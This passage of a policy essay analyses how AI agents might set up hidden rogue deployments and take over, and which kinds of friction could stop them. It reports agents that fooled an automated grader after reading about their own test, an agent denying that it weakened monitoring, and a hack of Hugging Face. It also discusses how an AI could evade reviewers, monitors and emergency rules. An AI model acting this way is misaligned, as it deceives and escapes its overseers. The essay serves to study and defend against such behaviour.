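Cotra used the percentage to compare the attack with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, not to give a probability. In those earlier cases, single agents edited test cases or opened answer files they weren't supposed to see. By July, more than a thousand agents were working together on projects that outlasted any one of them. Cotra thinks another jump of that size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to want to keep a hidden deployment running inside the company. She expected them to be capable of this within six months, by about the end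 of February 2027.

So the figure describes how the agents behave and leaves out what people still have to do. Once a hidden deployment exists, Cotra's path needs several more kinds of help:

- The company keeps supplying computing. Cotra imagines 100, 1,000 or perhaps 10,000 rogue agents using a share too small to attract attention.
- The company keeps training more capable models, which the agents then recruit. Cotra says new ones appear every few weeks.
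- Staff hand over more and more of the research and the running of the company, including the work of investigating other AIs.
- Governments and armed forces come to depend on the company's systems.

The agents don't have to trick anyone into most of this. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra said that a rogue deployment would be "buried beneath the ocean of people voluntarily handing off stuff to AI agents". Something similar has already happened with computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* recalls that sceptics used to say AI would need magic to get billions of dollars' worth of it. Companies then provided it by ordinary means.

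A company that doesn't know which of its agents are rogue can cut them off only by cutting off all its agents, so refusal would also stop useful work. The rogue agents might then try to move to computers elsewhere. Cotra considers this less dangerous because AI companies have by far the most computing power and the newest models.

Cotra's date applies only to the hidden deployment. For the later stages, she says only that events could plausibly spiral into a takeover. Some readers misread her as forecasting a takeover within six months and objected that robots and biological weapons wouldn't be ready by then.

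The agents' behaviour also gives some reason for doubt, because they hardly thought about people. Those that gained control of an OpenAI research cluster on 19 July were so conspicuous that the company's security staff soon shut them down. Cotra finds this comforting but thinks it could easily change. The agents had read a research paper about their test and learned that an automated scorer might check their work, so they put enormous effort into fooling the scorer. Cotra thinks that if the paper had described human checkers, the agents would probably have tried to fool the humans, and might have read the staff's Slack messages to find out whether anyone had noticed them.

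This is plausible, since the agents already knew how to take turns and avoid interfering with one another. But nobody outside OpenAI can test it, because the company has blocked access to the main model involved.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published earlier in the year, was more cautious. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models for the report. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them highly robust against security measures, though it expected their robustness to increase substantially in the following months. The companies could redact their own information and could have left the exercise quietly, so the public version may be missing some unflattering details. The report supports the first stage of Cotra's path, but it doesn't cover whether people would then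 hand over a company or an army.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel worries that the first stage may already have happened. According to Platformer, he wrote that the public evidence is consistent with agents having set up a lasting deployment inside OpenAI in July or copied their own weights out of the company. He doubted that they had, because the results would be obvious by now. That is a good argument if the agents would have acted conspicuously soon after July, but a poor one if they would stay hidden and wait.

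Patel also expected events to move more slowly than Cotra feared. In the interview he guessed that superintelligence was five to ten years away, but in November he said he now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

Cotra's percentage is best read as a warning about how fast the agents changed in half a year. It is a poor guide to how close they came to power, because they had no control over what OpenAI trained next and no government had given them any power.

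### When delay protects

Many of the table's verdicts are delays, and a delay doesn't stop an AI unless people do something with the time. Above all, someone might discover the plan. If discovery happens at a steady rate r per month, the chance of it within D months is:

1 − e^(−rD)

With r = 0.05, or roughly a one-in-twenty chance of discovery each month, the chance of discovery is 14 per cent over 3 months and 70 per cent over 24. In *AI 2027*, the evidence against Agent-4 appears in September 2027, about three months before the suggested point of no return in December.

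But r probably won't stay steady, because an AI that learns to hide lowers it. If r starts at 0.05 and halves every six months, the chance of discovery within 24 months is 33 per cent, compared with 70 per cent if r stays at 0.05. The chance never exceeds 35 per cent, however long people wait, and extending the delay from 12 months to 24 raises it by less than six percentage points.

Cotra reached a similar conclusion without a formula. She told the Dwarkesh Podcast that much more time would give people more chances to notice a hidden deployment, but that they might still miss it even if progress took twice as long.

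People can also raise r, the monthly rate of discovery. If better monitoring doubled it from 0.05 to 0.1 after six months, the chance of discovery within 24 months would be 88 per cent. Spending six months building a monitor that the AI can't fool could therefore help more than waiting several years without one.

Nobody knows the value of r, and it can't be estimated from the incidents of 2026 because they include only the cases somebody found. Outsiders also start looking late. When Patel interviewed Cotra, he pointed out that the best public model had been in use inside its developer since February, about six months earlier. In *AI 2027*, a gap that long would cover the whole period from the first evidence to the point of no return.

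Discovery isn't always enough either. A whistleblower exposes the evidence against Agent-4 within weeks, and the committee still votes to continue.

A company that pauses before any rogue deployment exists needs only its own staff to comply. If it waits until hidden agents have spread, those agents may interfere with the pause. Patel compared pausing at that point to getting rid of mosquitoes in Florida.

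### How much AI improves while people wait

The value of a month's delay also depends on how much AI improves in that month. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. This loss is measured before the training that turns the model into an assistant.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast.

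At the newer rate, six months bring as much improvement on this measure as about three and a half years did before, so it matters a great deal whether a delay stops research or only the use of an AI. If officials take six months to review a military AI while its developer keeps working, the developer will have a much better model by the end. If the developer can then deliver that model as a routine update, the officials' approval will cover a model they never examined. A pause in training avoids this problem, at least for the company that pauses.

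The sevenfold figure may exaggerate the trend. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. The gains from two years of research would then have appeared all at once around March 2026, where the line bends. gw doesn't insist on this explanation but thinks the analysis should have covered it. If gw is right, the line should become less steep once OpenAI has caught up.

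Loss also omits part of what makes a model capable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's and pointed out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Models learn to solve scientific problems and write code during that stage, so a model could become more dangerous without any change in its loss.

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress and said its internal capability index had risen steadily, according to Decrypt. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview published on 29 November that AI's help in building its successors had been a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

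Broader measures suggest some acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of it in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The case for some acceleration is therefore fairly good, but the case for a sevenfold acceleration rests on one company, one measure and less than a year of data.

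In July 2026, nearly 1,400 technology company employees asked the American government to start planning for a coordinated slowdown of AI development, according to Platformer. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Investors complained that the leading companies wanted regulation to protect them from competition, or that a slowdown would threaten open-source AI.

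Pachocki has since proposed using loss, along with other measurements, to set shared limits of the kind OpenAI favours. As Kaplan describes the idea, each company would stay below a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A fixed pause can end without anyone having learned more, but this kind would last until monitoring had improved, and better monitoring raises r.

### Does *AI 2027* run too smoothly?

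The MIRI essay mostly praises *AI 2027* and predicts a similar catastrophe, but it calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth". Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario by choosing the most plausible next event at each step. People who plan building work that way usually finish late, because they leave out problems that are each unlikely, and at least one nearly always occurs.

The error can be large. Suppose a plan has twelve stages, each with an 80 per cent chance of taking one month and a 20 per cent chance of taking four. A story that gives every stage its most likely length lasts a year. But the plan takes about 19 months on average, and the chance that all twelve stages take only one month each is about 7 per cent.

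The essay's examples of such problems include tariffs on processors, a major terrorist attack, a war and a chief executive who turns out to be a criminal. Adding any one of them would make the story more realistic overall, even though that particular event would probably not happen. The essay therefore gives the end of 2027 as roughly the most likely date for losing control but puts the median around 2030 or 2031.

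The essay also predicts more obstacles within research itself. Combining the output of huge numbers of AI workers could take more and more computing, just as large companies need more and more management. Groups of AIs might also persuade one another to rebel, which would disrupt the work. According to the essay, the scenario's fourfold speed-up in early 2027 is too high, but not by much.

A slower scenario isn't necessarily safer. The essay predicts many alarms, all ambiguous enough that people in power learn to ignore them, and it expects rival companies to stay closer together than in *AI 2027*. It also finds the slowdown ending far too optimistic about coordination. It predicts that if America and China both paused, enthusiasts would take the models to other countries and start again. In the formula, D is larger, but r stays low and people may do little with what they discover.

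In July 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected that in *AI 2027* the leading AI becomes immensely powerful while everyone else's defences stay about the same. He expected people to use AI too, to protect themselves against disease, hacking and manipulation. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay to annotate it, in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

The attack on Hugging Face was an early test of this argument. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, concluded that the defenders' AI was inadequate. That seems too harsh, because AI helped to detect the attack and, according to Hugging Face, let its investigators "match the adversary's speed". But the agents had already got in by then, and commercial models had refused to help, so defenders can't rely on having those models in an emergency.

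They may also need AI from a different source than the attacker's. Patel suggested that models with independent origins would be more likely to report a conspiracy, since copies of one model tend to think alike. Cotra doubts that open-source models could keep the most advanced systems in check, because the open-source models will be much less capable. But she thinks one could serve as an inspector that both America and China trust, if both countries can examine how it was trained.

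Kokotajlo and his coauthors have accepted part of the criticism about pace. They allowed from the start that the sequence in *AI 2027* might run five times slower, and their 2026 story gives the leading company close rivals. They revised their dates by about a year and a half in July 2025, and that September Kokotajlo was talking about human-level AI by 2029. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, has superintelligence arriving in 2030 if governments don't agree to delay it.

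Later dates give governments more time to prepare, but they do less to raise the chance of catching a disloyal AI. That chance depends on the time between the first disloyal AI and the point of no return. If the whole sequence started two years later and ran at the same speed, people would still have about three months to catch it. If it ran five times slower, they would have about fifteen months, and at a steady r of 0.05 the chance of discovery would rise from 14 to 53 per cent.

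## Which kinds of friction still hold against a capable AI

Delay gives people more time to discover an AI's plan, but an AI that knows how they will search for it can prepare. A scenario can therefore include years of friction and still end badly. Friction counts as a safeguard only if it stops or exposes a harmful plan even when the AI knows about the friction and tries to get around it.

### Five tests

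A safeguard has to pass five tests:

- It works when the AI knows about it. OpenAI's agents read a paper about their own test and prepared for the scorer it described, so a check that relies on surprise may work only once.
- It doesn't depend on a tired person's attention. The on-call staff who let a test continue on 27 June were working on a Saturday.
- The AI doesn't run it or write its reports. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 designed much of the system that monitors it.
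- The party in a hurry can't waive it alone. The governments in *AI 2027* waive the rules for the robot factories because they want the factories quickly.
- It ends in a refusal or an exposure. A queue for chips holds up an order without anyone asking what the chips are for.

Few frictions pass all five tests, but some can make up for one another's weaknesses. Neither a four-month wait for chips nor an investigation that always finishes a month too late would stop an AI alone, but together they might, because the wait would give the investigation time to finish.

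The table gives a verdict on nine kinds of friction, inferred from how each has worked so far.

| Friction | Main weakness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Physical lead times | They end in a wait | Buys time only |
| Few-supplier chokepoints | Trusted customers get through | Strong against strangers |
| Outside parties who guard their own interests | They act only when the plan affects them | Strong against open attacks |
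| Sign-off by several organisations | They often read the same report | Strong if each gathers its own evidence |
| Automatic halts | Something has to trigger them | Strong if the AI can't reach the trigger |
| Identity checks | The AI can try again or hire a real person | Weak |
| Procurement paperwork | The buyer can waive it | Weak |
| Permits | Governments suspend them in emergencies | Weak without an inspection |
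| Workers' refusal | Employers can replace them | Strong while nobody else can do the work |

Physical lead times can slow down even a capable AI. No official can waive the weeks a wafer spends in a chip factory, though an AI might eventually redesign the process. But the finished chips go to whoever ordered them, so the delay helps only if somebody investigates the customer in the meantime.

A chokepoint such as TSMC can refuse an order and leave the buyer with no alternative. This is a good safeguard against an unknown customer, although Huawei got past it with one plausible front company. It offers almost no protection against an AI company that has bought chips for years and is now acting on its AI's advice.

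Outside parties don't need to be told to protect themselves, and Hugging Face stopped the July attack before OpenAI knew about it. Banks and insurers have similar reasons to watch their own systems. But a more careful AI would avoid victims who were watching, and some plans have no obvious victim until a late stage. For example, nobody would have a reason to call the police about an AI that earned its money honestly and spent it on factories.

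Human fatigue doesn't affect automatic halts, but something has to trigger them. OpenAI's central halt system, for example, depends on a decision by a person or team. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that people's ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept up with AI's capabilities. Some halts also end automatically. American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes when the main share index falls 7 per cent, as they did four times in March 2020, and then restart without anyone deciding that they should. An automatic restart suits a market panic but would be a poor way to deal with a disloyal AI.

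Identity checks are weak because they rely on what customers say about themselves, which an AI can change. Remote workers with stolen identities have passed them at hundreds of American companies. Checks on what the customer is buying are better. An AI that orders DNA can invent a name, but it has to give the supplier the sequence it wants, even if it disguises the sequence's purpose.

Workers can refuse to cooperate even if the AI expects them to, and no form or waiver can replace their labor. But refusal works only if they know what they are refusing and their employer needs them. In August 1981 President Reagan fired more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers and kept planes flying with supervisors, military controllers and staff who hadn't joined the strike. Those controllers had rare skills, whereas the builders in *AI 2027* would be much easier to replace because the AI can coach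 them through a phone.

### Rules that disappear in an emergency

Procurement paperwork and permits don't rule out a fast takeover, even though they cause much of the delay in ordinary life. Governments remove these requirements when they are frightened, so an AI could get rid of them by frightening a government.

Eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, Congress passed the First War Powers Act, which let the President exempt government agencies from the usual laws on contracts. The pandemic had a similar effect in Britain. In *Investigation into government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), the National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, found that £10.5 billion of the £17.3 billion in new pandemic contracts awarded by the end of July 2020 had been awarded without competition.

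Permitting delays can shrink just as quickly. President Trump declared a national energy emergency in January 2025, though no war or epidemic was under way, and three months later the Interior Department announced emergency procedures for energy and mining projects on federal land. Environmental reviews that used to take about a year would take 14 days, and fuller reviews that took two years would take 28 days.

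These governments often had good reasons. Hospitals needed masks within days, and competitive bidding would have taken weeks. But a false emergency removes the same rules as a real one, and Agent-5's warning about Chinese weapons would look real to most officials.

Some rules that seem like paperwork do more than make people wait, because they require someone other than the seller to check whether a product works. Review of COVID-19 antibody tests by the US drug regulator, the FDA, was one such rule. On 16 March 2020, the FDA allowed companies to sell the tests without its review, provided they had checked the tests themselves. Many poor tests reached the market, and on 4 May the FDA began requiring companies to submit their evidence. A government laboratory had meanwhile been testing the kits independently. In *The FDA's Experience with Covid-19 Antibody Tests* (2021), two FDA officials,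 Shuren and Stenzel, admitted that the March policy was flawed.

An inspector who answers to the people who want the work done quickly isn't much use either. In 1943 a Senate committee led by Harry Truman reported that a Curtiss-Wright plant in Ohio had been producing defective aircraft engines, with the approval of inspectors from the army, which badly wanted engines. Workers at the plant had alerted the committee's investigators. The committee could expose this because the army couldn't order it to stop.

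American slaughterhouses cannot legally operate without a federal inspector present, so they have to stop production if the inspectors stay home. When budget cuts threatened to send meat inspectors home in 2013, the industry lobbied for money to keep them at work, and Congress provided $55 million. A rule like this makes businesses that are in a hurry want more inspection.

The same could apply to the special economic zones in *AI 2027*. A building permit would delay a robot factory by some months, and both governments would readily waive it. A rule that no factory may run without an inspector on site would cause much less delay, and it would give somebody the chance to ask what the robots were for. A body outside the military would choose the inspector, who could enter any part of the factory. The governments could still repeal the rule, but they would have to do so openly, against the objections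 of inspectors who had already been inside the factories.

### Five checks or one

Important decisions usually need several organisations to agree. Suppose n of them review a plan, each has a probability p of catching what is wrong with it, and any one can stop it. If they work independently, the chance that the plan gets through is:

(1 − p)^n

If five independent checks each have a 30 per cent chance of catching a plan, it has a 17 per cent chance of getting past all of them. But if all five rely on the same AI's report, they amount to one check, and the plan has a 70 per cent chance of getting through. A sixth check based on that report would not change this figure, but one based on independently gathered evidence would cut it to 49 per cent.

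Even 70 per cent is optimistic if the AI with the plan also writes the report. It could leave out the information reviewers need to catch the plan, and then all of them would miss it.

The rule for combining the answers also matters. If three of the five reviewers must object to stop the plan, it gets through 84 per cent of the time, even though the reviewers are just as independent and alert. The committee in *AI 2027* decides by majority, so four of its members can vote against keeping Agent-4 without changing the outcome.

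Safety engineers use the term "common-cause failure" when one cause disables several protections at once. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to some foam while checking for air leaks with a candle. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled all of one reactor's emergency core-cooling systems, which were separate but had cables that ran close together. Operators cooled the reactor with other pumps, and American regulators later required plants to keep such cables apart.

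Engineers often estimate what share of failures would affect every backup at the same time, and the same method works for reviews. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the AI has corrupted evidence on which all the reviewers rely, and that otherwise they work independently. Five reviewers would then let the plan through 25 per cent of the time instead of 17. Adding more reviewers would help a little, but protecting the evidence would help more, because even a thousand reviewers couldn't bring the figure below 10 per cent.

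Some common causes involve no fault. Barrett and colleagues stress that a system can become dangerous "even when every component is behaving exactly as intended". For example, five agencies might each correctly check their own part of a robot factory, from the wiring to the fire exits, while none is responsible for asking why the factory needs so many robots.

Reviewers may also check less carefully because they know others are checking. The political scientist Scott Sagan made this argument about guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), and also warned that each extra guard might be a thief. In August 2007, airmen in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several crews should have checked the missiles along the way, but each apparently assumed that the one before had done so, and no one noticed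 the mistake for about 36 hours.

The two-person rule for nuclear weapons is meant to avoid some of these problems. American rules require at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. In a missile launch centre, the two officers' key switches are too far apart for one person to turn both.

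The two-person rule requires both people to understand the task. In *AI 2027*, people can barely follow what Agent-4 is doing by September 2027, so a human who signed off its work would not meet the standard the air force sets for a junior officer. Another AI could be the second "person" if it had a different origin from the first and could follow the work, though nobody can yet be sure that two such AIs wouldn't collude. The rule also guards only against unauthorised use, and leaves the President free to order a launch alone. It would do little to stop leaders who had sincerely accepted an AI's bad advice.

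### The White House accord and state laws

The American government began trying to add friction on purpose in September 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House agreement on independent audits and internal controls. Duball described the agreement as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company has since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls by the end of January. SpaceX now appears on the list in place of xAI. The promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

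Outside auditors could pass most of the tests, but it matters who chooses and pays them, and the AI companies have agreed to hire their own. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe an experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally hired their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just under the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

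Reporting rules would let outsiders know when something had gone wrong. California, Illinois and New York have laws on AI incidents, but they require little more than a summary even when an incident is reportable. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, think the July attack probably fell below the laws' reporting thresholds, so OpenAI might never have had to report it. They want standard rules on what companies must report about models used internally, to whom and how soon. Linch, in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, wants outside auditors to monitor all internal use and compulsory logs of what untested models do.

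Logs would be more useful than incident reports against a deceptive AI, provided the AI couldn't edit them. A company that uses its own models to help write incident reports might unknowingly repeat a false account. This could easily have happened with the agent that denied weakening OpenAI's monitoring. An investigator who can read the original logs doesn't have to rely on the report.

### Three bills in Congress

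Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures, but none has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require advanced models to be evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the evaluations. A developer would find this requirement hard to waive. But Hashim and colleagues describe it as a condition of release, and OpenBrain's most dangerous models do their damage before release.

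The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. It would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Regulators could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let regulators ban fully automated AI research. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the Act's sponsors, wants a law under which "Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

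On paper, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to passing all five tests. Its evaluators would examine the model directly, the company couldn't send them away, and the Commerce Secretary could block the model's release. The main problem is that, while the power to issue emergency halts would begin almost at once, most of the other provisions wouldn't take effect for 18 months. In *AI 2027*, the whole period from automated coding to superintelligence lasts nine months.

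A July version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, described in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) and since revised, shows how an emergency power might work. The Act would set no binding federal safety standards, but under the July version the largest developers would have to retain a licensed outside verifier with access to their unredacted records at any time. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, which is about five months of research at the fastest pace in *AI 2027*. The Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

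A provisional order under that version expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary makes a new finding. So if officials lose interest or can't agree, the model comes back when the order expires. It would be safer to keep the model switched off until the developer had shown that the problem was solved. But a government can abuse a power to shut companies down, and a federal judge has already found that the Pentagon retaliated unlawfully against Anthropic. An expiry date limits that abuse, as do the rights to a hearing and court review, which the July version also provides.

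Fines alone might not be enough to enforce such an order. The July maximum of $10 million a day comes to $3.65 billion a year, about a tenth of OpenBrain's revenue in 2026. A company that expected to win the race to superintelligence would willingly pay that. The threat of prosecution for wilful violations would probably do more to deter its executives.

All three bills also rely on officials to use their powers. In *AI 2027* the White House is in as much of a hurry as OpenBrain, and a Commerce Secretary who works for the President would be unlikely to block the company's best model. Courts, states that keep their own laws, and an inspector whose findings Congress could read would offer some protection. The regulator also needs enough staff. For example, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) says a proposed check by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would be effective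 only if the centre could keep up with every new frontier model.

### Planning for a rogue AI

If an AI does escape, governments will have to act without much preparation. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommended agreed warning signs, regular exercises for developers, and protected channels for employees to tell the government what they had seen. Ordinary security tools might fail to contain an AI that had gained control of significant resources before anyone detected it.

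*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the President's most senior national security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, so an AI could delay its opponents by making its attack look like somebody else's. Many participants thought that if the culprit was an AI, it might already have spread too far for them to respond effectively. They wanted a detailed plan in place before the crisis began.

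The drastic options are poor. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, looked at three that the United States might attempt alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world:

- Nuclear explosions in space would send out electromagnetic pulses that can destroy electronics. Covering the mainland United States strongly enough would take 50 to 100 of them, and a tenth of the world's land about 150. A windowless building with metal walls would cut the pulse inside to a tenth of its strength. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of an attack and fire back.
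- Shutting down the internet would slow the AI's spread, but the network has so many routes that a complete shutdown is unlikely, and hospitals and emergency services use it too.
- A specialised AI could hunt the rogue one. Nobody has built such a system, and people might lose control of it as well.

Vermeer concludes that none of these is likely to be reliable, so preventing the situation matters most. The study deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which should work much better only while the AI is still in a few known places. Friction that exposes an AI while it is still in its developer's building is therefore far more useful than anything a government could do after it had spread.

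Other countries would need plans too. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) draws on the emergency management system China has built since the early 2000s, and notes that a Chinese framework for AI safety already recognises loss of control as a threat. But if each country plans separately, they could easily reach incompatible conclusions, as RAND's players did.

### What friction costs

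Friction also slows people who are doing nothing wrong. If five independent reviewers each block 5 per cent of harmless projects by mistake, together they will block nearly a quarter of them. A hospital may have to wait for a diagnostic tool, or a city for a power line. A small company may give up because it can't afford the lawyers.

Friction can hurt defenders most, because they are often in the greatest hurry, as Hugging Face's investigators were when commercial AI models refused their requests. An AI company that pauses to satisfy a regulator may also delay work on better monitoring. A critic could reasonably say that a rogue AI won't follow rules, so they bind only the people who do.

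That last point is true, but the AI's human helpers usually do obey rules. A chip maker that must check its customers, or an army that can't install an update without an outside test, gets in the AI's way even if the AI obeys no rules. The objection is much stronger against friction that only delays everyone equally. Most of that friction protects nobody by the five tests, so governments could remove much of it and lose little.

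They can also make checks faster without making them weaker. Five 30-day reviews take 150 days in sequence but only 30 in parallel, and reviewers who work at the same time can't copy one another's conclusions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the American government paid companies to manufacture vaccine doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, which removed months of waiting. But the trials still enrolled tens of thousands of people, and independent boards examined the results. The FDA, which had let antibody tests onto the market without review, kept the independent check on vaccines and still authorised the first one within a year.

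Lawmakers can also limit which companies bear the cost. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a permanent outside verifier. However, a smaller company may one day build a dangerous model, and the July summary mentions a power to raise the thresholds but none to lower them.

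To help defenders, Covino and colleagues suggest giving government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure special access to models with strong cyber abilities. This access would have to be arranged before an attack, because during one an AI can claim to be a defender as convincingly as anyone else. A company that relaxes its restrictions for every urgent request will eventually help the attacker. A hospital or power company that had proved its identity in person months earlier could get help within minutes.
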